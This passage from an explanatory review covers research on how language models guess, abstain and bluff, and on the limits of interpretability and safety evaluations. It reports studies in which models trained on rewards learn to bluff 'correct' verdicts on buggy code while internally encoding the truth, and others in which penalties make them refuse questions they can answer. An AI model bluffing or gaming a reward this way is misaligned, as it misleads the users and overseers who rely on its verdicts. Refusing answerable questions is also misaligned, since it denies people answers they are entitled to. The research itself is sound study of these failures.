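| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. When the question included a statement that errors carried no penalty and an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and scored slightly higher than o4-mini, with 21.8 percent correct against 20.2 percent.

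As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into every question. They tested this with a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the method cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated error penalty of 1, the method raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.55. With a stated penalty of 0, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose from 71 to 73 percent.

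However, stating the penalty did not eliminate overconfidence. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the double check all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, and higher still by answering only the ones they were very likely to get right.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found even less response to stated penalties. They gave eleven leading models questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. The models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of questions and got more than 10 percent wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90 percent right and 10 percent wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains scores 0. The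 two studies used different models and questions, which may explain why one found some response and the other almost none. In both, the models answered far more often than the scoring rule justified.

### Training with a penalty for errors

Because instructions had so little effect, Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into the training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer scored 1 point, "I don't know" scored 0 and an error lost *L* points.

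On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, a small model trained without a penalty gave wrong answers about 15 percent of the time. With a penalty of 1, it did so less than 2 percent of the time. The model abstained on about 60 percent of the harder puzzles but only 10 percent of the easier ones, so it had learned something about which puzzles it could solve.

Some of the model's abstentions were unnecessary. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again whenever it abstained, up to 64 times, abstentions fell from 19.5 to 0.5 percent and correct answers rose from 77.5 to 92.5 percent. The model therefore correctly answered about four in five of the puzzles it had first declined.

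In a second experiment, on competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent and raised abstentions from almost none to 34.4 percent. Correct answers fell from about 89 to 63 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much an error harms the user. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 10, the cautious model averages 0.35 points per question and the original averages −0.25. If an error loses only 1 point, the original scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.60. The two score the same when an error loses about 3 points.

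With a penalty of 10 on the logic puzzles, the model was abstaining on 97 percent of the easier puzzles after about 80 training steps. By step 300 it had recovered, abstaining on 10 percent of those while still abstaining on more than 95 percent of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it did not recover and ended up abstaining on everything.

### How a penalty can silence a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can fall silent even on questions it can answer. They identify three conditions for this collapse:

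- Answering every question loses points on average.
- Abstention is a separate action that the model can choose during training.
- The model decides whether to answer different questions through a shared mechanism with a limited range, so a push towards silence on hard questions also affects easy ones.

In the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse.

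The collapse is hard to reverse because a model that almost never answers gets almost no push from training to start again, even on questions where an answer would earn points. If the model answers with probability *a*, the push on the log-odds of answering is *a*(1 − *a*) times the expected gain from answering. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) is 0.25 at *a* = 0.5, but only about 0.001 at *a* = 0.001.

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and expect it to prevent extremes like this one. Che and colleagues prove that the pull of the usual version, the KL penalty, on the log-odds is scaled by the same factor *a*(1 − *a*), so the pull towards the original behaviour weakens as the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which would look like steady improvement to a developer watching that curve.

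The researchers tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, using 500 held-out questions that the model could answer reliably. The median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. In a comparison run, the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions and the median stayed at 1.000, so the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

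In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and stayed nearly silent for about 6,000 steps before it recovered and the median returned to 1.0. A collapse can therefore be temporary, but few developers would wait that long for a model that appears to have stopped answering.

A common training method can also change the penalty. It compares several responses to the same question and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. Once the model abstains so often that each group contains at most one answer, the rescaling removes the size of the penalty and leaves only its sign. The threshold then moves to 0.5. With a penalty of 4.5 the threshold should be 0.82, but this training would also encourage answers with a 0.5 to 0.82 chance of being correct, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

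The fix is to stop offering abstention during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer withholds answers below a confidence threshold only when people use the model. Training rewards the model for correct answers and also grades its reported confidence with a proper scoring rule, under which honest probabilities earn the best average score.

Rewarding honest confidence alone would give a model another way to score well without saying anything useful. Under the rule Che and colleagues use, an honest model with a 30 percent chance of being right averages 0.79 points, but it could earn a full point by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. To remove this incentive in every case, the reward for correctness has to outweigh the reward for honest confidence.

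With the repair, the share of questions the smaller model answered rose from 47 percent to about 80 percent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. The larger model answered 98 percent of questions, and its accuracy reached 94 percent. These experiments used one family of models and training questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. A separate program read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiments do not show whether confidence stated in words would work as well. Che and colleagues also note that earlier projects, such as TruthRL, reduced false answers without a collapse. Those projects used a penalty of 1, and answering may well have gained points overall on their training data.

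### When training produces bluffing

A penalty for errors makes "I don't know" a safe answer, because its reward is the same whatever the truth is. Other reward schemes make a confident claim the safe choice. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that has to say whether a computer program is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. No test can confirm the answer "correct", because tests can only reveal bugs. If the model is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever no test fails, it can therefore bluff and still be rewarded on every buggy program whose bugs the tests miss.

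Suppose the bluff receives a reward of *b*, a valid counterexample receives *r*, and the model's counterexamples are valid with probability *p*. An honest attempt receives *pr* on average, so Bottman and Oblomkov predict that honesty survives training when *pr*/*b* is greater than 1. A developer can measure *p* before training starts.

The same formula covers abstention. Adding *L* to every payoff doesn't change which choice is better, and the scores become 1 + *L* for a correct answer, *L* for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. Abstaining now has the guaranteed payoff, and the model should keep answering as long as *L* is below *p*/(1 − *p*). This is the limit derived above for a model that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones.

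They tested the prediction in seven settings: two models that judged programs, four versions of a logic task, and one set of school mathematics problems with abstention. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict at most 20 percent of the time. In the mathematics setting, the model began with 70.1 percent accuracy, so the predicted limit was a penalty of about 2.3. The model kept answering at a penalty of about 3 and stopped answering at about 9. The formula was therefore a little too pessimistic there, as it was in one of the logic settings. For the two models that judged programs, the results show only that the threshold lies between 0.95 and 2.

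Models can survive slightly below the threshold because *p* changes during training. Bluffs replace honest attempts, but honesty recovers if the remaining attempts improve fast enough. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. The average reward started out the same, but it no longer rose as the model improved. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed. Of the nine runs with a checker, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that a similar competition between bluffing and improvement could explain why Mohamadi and colleagues' model recovered from near-silence at a penalty of 10 but not at 20.

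Greatly increasing the reward for honest verdicts is not a safe solution either. At a ratio of 3, the two models that judged programs became very good at spotting bugs but called about half of the correct programs buggy. They had recognised 80 and 74 percent of the correct programs before training, and 79 and 78 percent at a ratio of 2. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a large reward for checked attempts and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder logic task, three runs that followed this schedule stayed at least 67 percent honest at a reward level where runs without the schedule fell to between 4 and 15 percent.

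Models that had learned to bluff still carried the right answer internally. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activity on the logic task, to tell statements that followed from the given facts from those that did not. They then applied the classifier unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one statement of each kind, the classifier ranked the two correctly 92 to 99 percent of the time, although the models now said that almost everything followed.

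All of these models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results come from a single run, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the exact threshold in a commercial model.

### Reading a hallucination rate

The best-known current figures on guessing come from AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its main score, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it by the same amount, and there is no penalty for refusing to answer.

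The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026 and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late October. Argon may be much more reliable, but the rate alone cannot establish this, because a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero.

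Two hypothetical models with the same 4 percent rate can differ widely in accuracy. Out of 100 questions, one model answers 50 correctly and 2 incorrectly and abstains on 48, which gives it an accuracy of 50 percent and an index score of 48. The other answers 1 correctly and 4 incorrectly and abstains on 95, which gives it an accuracy of 1 percent and an index score of −3.

Real rankings also show that a low hallucination rate doesn't require high accuracy. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, at 67 percent, and an index score of 43. Those two numbers imply that Fable answered about 24 percent of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 73 percent, meaning that when it didn't answer correctly, it usually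 gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

A model can have a lower rate without saying less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, compared with 92 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

It is harder to raise a score on the index by abstaining, since a model that always abstains scores 0. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one, so always abstaining would have beaten nearly all of them. By September 2026 the best score was 44.

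### Developers' rules on vague answers

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague because it does not set the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Any penalty above zero is consistent with the ranking, so it does not settle whether a model should answer at 10 percent confidence or only at 90 percent.

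Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should generally avoid being deliberately vague, and notes that openly declining to answer need not be vague. The word "deliberately" leaves room for a speaker who knows nothing more exact to give a reply like Grice's "Somewhere in the South of France".

Open refusals are also easier to measure than vague answers. Anyone can count how often a model says "I don't know", but a grader has to decide whether a hedged answer is correct, wrong or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories don't cover replies such as "I would guess...". If an AI grader gives credit for hedged text, a model can earn points by hedging. Che and colleagues warn that their repair becomes less reliable the more often this happens.

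## Interpretability hypotheses that fit any network

In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, small models that learned to bluff still encoded the right answers internally, and a simple classifier could extract those answers. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to go further and work out which algorithm a network runs. If they succeeded, they could predict what a model would do on untested inputs.

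Almost any hypothesis about how a network works would pass some of the standard interpretability tests, and networks with random weights can pass them too. For example, the hypothesis "this model adds two-digit numbers by working out whether to carry a one" sounds specific because there are other ways to add, but passing these tests would do little to rule those out.

### A two-step algorithm inside a network

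Imagine a task with four inputs, each 0 or 1, split into two pairs. The answer is "yes" if the inputs are equal in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm first records whether the inputs in each pair are equal, then answers "yes" if the two records agree.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small neural network that implements this algorithm. The first unit in its first layer computes the first input minus the second, or 0 if the result is negative. The second unit does the same with the two inputs reversed, so these two units are equal exactly when the first pair of inputs matches. The third and fourth units do the same for the second pair. Later layers combine all four units into one number, which is 0 for "yes" and positive for "no".

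A network could get the right answers without using these two steps, so researchers change its internal state and watch the output. Geiger and colleagues defend the view that a network implements an algorithm if its states correspond to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. This relation is called *causal abstraction*.

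The usual test is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copies part of the internal state from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run finish. The researcher then does the same with the algorithm and compares the answers. Here is one such swap for the record of whether the first pair matches, which should be in the first two units:

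| | Base 1, 1, 0, 1 | Source 0, 1, 1, 0 | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair matches | yes | no | no |
| Second pair matches | no | no | no |
| Algorithm's answer | no | yes | yes |
| Network's first layer | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Network's answer | no | yes | yes |

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source, and the answers match on all of them. If a researcher wrongly looked for the first pair's record in the third and fourth units, the accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as guessing. In this simple setting, the test can distinguish a right hypothesis from a wrong one.

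Larger networks rarely store each variable in separate units, so researchers use an *alignment map*, a function that translates the network's internal states into the variables of the proposed algorithm. The map turns a layer's state into an equally long list of new numbers and reserves some of them for each variable. The researcher swaps the reserved numbers, translates the list back into a network state, and lets the network continue. Researchers usually train the map on many swaps, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the network's answers agree with the algorithm's. They then measure the map's accuracy on new swaps.

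### How a translation can do the algorithm's work

Geiger and colleagues also give an example of how much a translation can change. Their second circuit solves the same task differently, by computing the final answer in a single step and storing it. It also records whether the first pair matches, but nothing in the circuit uses that record.

A translation can still turn this circuit into the two-step algorithm. It keeps the unused record as "the first pair matches" and defines "the second pair matches" as "the record and the stored answer agree", which is correct for every input. If a researcher then changes "the first pair matches" but keeps "the second pair matches" fixed, this definition means the stored answer must change too. The output then changes as it would in the two-step algorithm, even though the record has no influence on the output in the original circuit.

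Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar is possible in almost any network if researchers put no limit on the alignment map. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Two different inputs never produce the same state at any layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
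- At every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one of its own and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for interventions that use values real inputs can produce. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if rounding is ignored, the second assumption almost surely holds for randomly initialised transformers, the usual architecture of language models. They acknowledge that the third assumption can fail in some networks.

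The proof builds the map layer by layer. The main idea is as follows:

1. Each input leaves its own distinct state, so the state identifies the input.
2. The map can therefore work like a lookup table. For each state, it finds the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input and writes it into the reserved number. The spare numbers keep the information about the input.
3. After a swap, the reserved number comes from the source and the spare numbers come from the base. Together they determine what the algorithm would answer.
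4. The map then has to translate this mixture back into a network state. Some state produces the required answer, so the map can choose that one.

The map can contain the whole algorithm, so the network only has to represent different inputs differently and be able to produce every answer.

Suppose a researcher reports that a network implements a particular algorithm. If "implements" means only that some alignment map gives perfect accuracy, the claim is low-content, and a reader who already knows that the five assumptions hold learns nothing from it. If "implements" means that the network really works this way, the claim has plenty of content, but the existence of a perfect map is non-discriminating evidence for it, because a perfect map would exist for every rival algorithm too. Sutter and colleagues call unrestricted causal abstraction "vacuous", but this isn't vacuous truth in the strict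 sense, since there is a network with internal states to examine.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of three kinds. The simplest left the network's units unchanged. Linear maps could rotate or reflect the space of states. Non-linear maps were small, reversible neural networks whose size the researchers could vary.

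The first experiment used a version of the pair-matching task in which each input was a list of four numbers. With non-linear maps, accuracy for the two-step algorithm was close to perfect at every layer. With linear maps, it fell substantially at the network's third layer, so a researcher who used only linear maps might have concluded that the network compares the pairs early and that the comparisons are hard to reach later. The largest non-linear map reached over 80 percent accuracy even on a network with random weights.

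One algorithm did fail the test. It copied the first input and then computed the answer in one step, and its accuracy stayed at around 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, because the network's states seemed to contain the first input. Maps used in practice can fall well short of what the theorem allows, so a high score from a small map is still some evidence.

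The second task was *indirect object identification*. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to store whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

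Only the two larger models had learned the task, but with non-linear maps the researchers matched the algorithm to models of every size. For models with random weights, the accuracy was 100 percent. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. A random model cannot identify who should get the mango, so the map must have learned that during its own training. Oddly, the two smallest models were harder to match after training than before it.

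Accuracy during training depended heavily on the choice of map. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. With the largest non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect at every stage, even long before step 3,000. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

Sutter and colleagues also trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, and it scored poorly. Maps had done well on new sentences when both sets used the same names, so an ordinary held-out test was too easy.

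### Which maps to allow

The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, and in the experiment with names, linear maps didn't match the algorithm to an untrained model. One response is therefore to allow only linear maps, but this restriction depends on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks store concepts along straight directions in the space of their states. Other researchers have reported apparent exceptions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged along a helix. A linear map may miss a variable stored in such a form.

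Researchers who allow richer maps can find more kinds of representation, but risk fitting an algorithm that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They are inclined to trust linear maps in the experiment with names, because the maps' accuracy tracked the model's learning, but say they cannot justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

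Philosophers faced the same difficulty in defining when a physical system implements a computation. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and others proposed that it does so if some mapping from its states to the computation's states preserves the transitions between them. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive. David Chalmers responded that the system must also divide into parts whose causal relations match those in the computation.

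Geiger and colleagues build on this reply by replacing the loose idea of mirroring with causal abstraction, but they accept that someone still has to decide which translations to permit. They argue that such questions are best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. In the experiment with new names, for example, the map that failed could not predict what would happen beyond the cases it was trained on.

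If a network implements an algorithm only under a permitted map between the two, the claim "this network implements this algorithm" is incomplete until the speaker says which maps are permitted. The claim excludes more when fewer maps are permitted, but it may still not exclude enough.

### Linear maps can connect unrelated features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that linear maps can also lead researchers to features that a model doesn't use. They start with an imaginary language model that matches verbs to their subjects, writing "the key is" but "the keys are". They add one neuron, whose value is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original.

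A researcher now tests an absurd hypothesis, that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose the model also has a coordinate for grammatical number, and writes a plural verb when this coordinate is above 0. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so both have a value of −0.5. The researcher picks a direction halfway between the gender neuron and the number coordinate, at 45 degrees to each, and replaces the value along it for "the man" with the value for "the woman". The two subjects differ by 2 on the gender neuron, so the swap adds 1 to each coordinate. The neuron goes from −1 to 0, which has no effect. The number coordinate goes from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model writes "the man are".

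The intervention succeeds, although the model never uses gender to choose a verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. The same formula describes every swap of a single number under a linear map:

new state = base state + (source − base, measured along the read direction) × write direction

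A researcher can read along a direction that separates men from women and write along one that controls the verb. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the groups are far enough apart compared with the variation within each group. The map has to amplify the difference between the groups enough to change the output, while keeping the variation within each group too small to change it.

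Rotations are harder to exploit because they must read and write along the same direction and can't amplify anything. But Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

The experiments tested whether this happens in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated the full state and then applied another linear transformation to just two of the rotated coordinates. The maps were trained on two main tasks.

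One was the absurd hypothesis about gender and verbs, tested on a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. The maps gave strong effects across its layers. They also worked on Qwen2-1.5b, where the best map made the predicted verb about 17 times more likely relative to the other verb, compared with about 8 times for the best plain rotation. On GPT2-medium, rotations did as well as the more flexible maps, with a factor of about 12 for each. Using only rotations therefore may not always prevent the problem.

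The other task was two-digit addition, which researchers had studied seriously. Llama 3.1 8B does it with over 99 percent accuracy, and an interpretability benchmark included the hypothesis that the model uses a carry-one variable. If so, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to align this variable with the model. The more flexible maps made such swaps work, most effectively at layer 20, which looked like a discovery.

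Sutter and colleagues give several reasons to doubt it. When they deleted the two coordinates the map had picked out, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Deleting random pairs of coordinates left accuracy at 99.12 percent on average. The model can evidently add almost as well without the supposed carry feature. This isn't conclusive, because models sometimes compensate for a missing part.

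They then tried to make the same carry information change the answer by amounts other than 10, which is what a carry always adds in correct arithmetic. For each number from 1 to 9, they could train a map that made the carry change the answer by that number at least 96.6 percent of the time. This is the strongest evidence against the apparent discovery, because a test that "carrying a one adds 7" can also pass provides little support for "carrying a one adds 10".

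The geometry supported the same conclusion. For both tasks, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that steered the output. For ordinary agreement between a singular or plural subject and its verb, which the model does use, the two directions could line up.

The result doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable, since the model could store one in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues also don't define "unrelated" directions exactly, and give only conditions that they consider sufficient. The definition matters because of an earlier dispute. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described similar illusions, in which an intervention works partly through a direction that later layers don't use. Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature could also lie partly along such a direction. Sutter and colleagues answer that the mistake is joining two causally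 unrelated directions, whether or not the model uses both. Grammar makes it clear that the directions in the gender example are unrelated, but researchers might disagree about a subtler hypothesis.

Most parasite features are harmless because they fit hypotheses nobody would propose, such as that gender determines verb number. They become a problem when the hypothesis is plausible, as with the carry, and a researcher takes a high score as proof.

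### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time reported brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Some results were positive by chance because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and cites reports that most of the field's main methods have produced plausible explanations for random networks. In the paper's own demonstration, the researchers gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's internal activity. The probe could tell positive from negative reviews better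 than chance, although the network had learned nothing about reviews.

The paper separates four kinds of failure that researchers often lump together:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
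- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *A mismatch between measurement and claim*: for example, a probe can read a concept from the network's activity, and the researchers conclude that the network computes it.

The salmon result was an estimation error, which standard statistics can correct. The theorem on unrestricted maps is mainly about non-identifiability, which collecting more swaps of the same kind would not remove.

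To guard against explanations that a random network would also yield, the paper proposes a test:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score.
3. Make many copies of the network with the same architecture and fresh random weights. Apply the whole method to each one, including any training of probes or maps.
4. Count how many random networks score at least as high as the trained one.
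5. Add 1 to that count, and divide by the number of random networks plus 1.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the trained network were no different from the random ones. With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and 20 are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. The random networks are negative controls, meaning systems known to lack the property.

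The researchers applied the test to probes for three properties. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The probe's accuracy on the other layers was almost no evidence of what the model had learned to compute.

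This test measures what the trained layers add, so a layer that fails it may still contain the information. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment at the start of the network, and it remains after a pass through random layers.

The third experiment separated these contributions more directly by keeping the trained embeddings of a Pythia model and randomising only the later layers. A probe then predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activity when given their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location, and the figure fell to about 38 percent after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so in this case the model had learned something about geography beyond what the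 embeddings contained.

Researchers can test other questions by randomising one block of layers, using a copy of the model from partway through training, or shuffling the labels. Several of these comparisons need little compute, even for large models. However, a random network is a weak baseline. If a hypothesis fits the trained network better than a random one, that doesn't show that the trained network uses the proposed algorithm instead of another sensible one.

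### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked in two ways for sensible rival explanations of a network small enough to search thoroughly, and counted them. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

First, they went through every *circuit*, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output, and found 85 that could do the whole task on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates such as "and" and "or". Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, which gave 45,543 explanations in all.

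Second, they started from the algorithm. In a related search, they found 56 formulas that compute "exclusive or" with a few simple gates. They tried only two candidate algorithms on the network, but both achieved perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and together the two fitted the network in 159 different ways.

When two formulas both get a perfect score, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the score gives no reason to prefer either. The claim "the network uses this formula" sounds informative because naming the right one would provide about 5.8 bits of information if all 56 formulas were equally likely beforehand.

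As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first method, and fewer than 2 percent did under the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

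All of these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and nobody can list every circuit in a large one. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a network larger than these, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why.

One remedy researchers have proposed is to prefer the simplest explanation, using lists of explanatory virtues, compact proofs, or surprise accounting, which also counts what an explanation leaves unexplained. But simplicity alone did not single out one explanation in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, and in some cases it cannot. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with one input and two internal units, A and B. Each unit copies the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit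 with only A reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does a circuit with only B. Swapping the labels A and B would leave the network unchanged, so simplicity cannot be a reason to choose one circuit over the other.

Better interventions can rule out the wrong explanations. If the input is 0 and A is forced to be 1, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Forcing B to be 1 refutes the explanation that includes only A in the same way, which leaves only the explanation with both units. If at least one candidate is exactly right, adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the competing explanations.

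Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that having several explanations may be fine for someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour.

That defence works as long as the explanations agree on the cases that matter. Two explanations that fit every tested input can make different predictions about new inputs, which are usually the ones a safety researcher wants explained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits instead of picking one. For the network with two copies of its input, a researcher who had tested only circuits would report that either unit is enough to reproduce the behaviour, without yet claiming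 to know which one the network relies on.

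## Evaluations that could not have failed

Researchers cannot yet use interpretability to establish which algorithm a large model runs, so developers judge safety mostly by behaviour. They give a model hundreds or thousands of prompts, some designed to provoke harm, and report what it did. Passing such an evaluation is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have failed and an acceptable one would probably have passed.

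### Mayo's severity requirement

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2018) builds a general theory of evidence on the idea that a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed it if false. The weakest version, which she expects everyone to accept, is that nobody has evidence for a claim if they have done nothing to rule out ways it may be false. She calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement with the claim and could hardly have found a flaw in it.

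In clinical trials that began at Duke University in 2007, more than 100 patients signed up for chemotherapy chosen by a new prediction model. Researchers usually check such a model on data they did not use to build it. According to a student who raised concerns, the developers had removed over half of the samples and kept those that fitted the model best. This would have made the model do well on the remaining samples whether or not it could predict anything. When researchers at another centre kept the test data separate, the model's predictions were no better than chance.

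Mayo's stronger version makes severity a matter of degree. A claim has passed a severe test if the test would very probably have given a worse result were the claim false. Her later paper *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) keeps this definition. Severity depends on the claim, so the same result can test one claim severely and another weakly. Suppose a model gives no harmful output on 520 independent prompts. If its true rate of harmful output were 1 percent, the chance of seeing at least one would have been 99.5 percent, so the claim "the rate is below 1 percent" has passed a severe test. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, that chance would have been only 41 percent, so the claim "the rate is below 0.1 percent" has not passed one.

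The best-known objection is that a claim can pass a severe test and still be almost certainly false. The philosopher Colin Howson gave the example of a disease that one person in a thousand has, and a test for it that is wrong 5 percent of the time, both for people who have the disease and for people who don't. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the claim "this person has the disease" has passed a test that it would very probably have failed if it were false. But the probability that the claim is true is only about 2 percent, because healthy people are so much more common.

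Mayo replies that classical tests are not meant for this case. When a person is drawn at random from a population with a known rate of disease, the right method is to calculate the probability of disease with Bayes' rule. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, agrees with Mayo on this. The wider dispute is about whether people want to know how probable a claim is or how well it has been tested, and Dethier thinks neither side has an argument that would persuade the other.

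The objection has some force for AI models. Nobody knows what share of new frontier models are unsafe, so there is no base rate to put into Bayes' rule, and Mayo could fairly say that her theory is meant for this situation. But a regulator's decision on whether to allow a release depends on how probable it is that the model is unsafe, and severity alone doesn't provide that probability.

### The evidence in *n* clean trials

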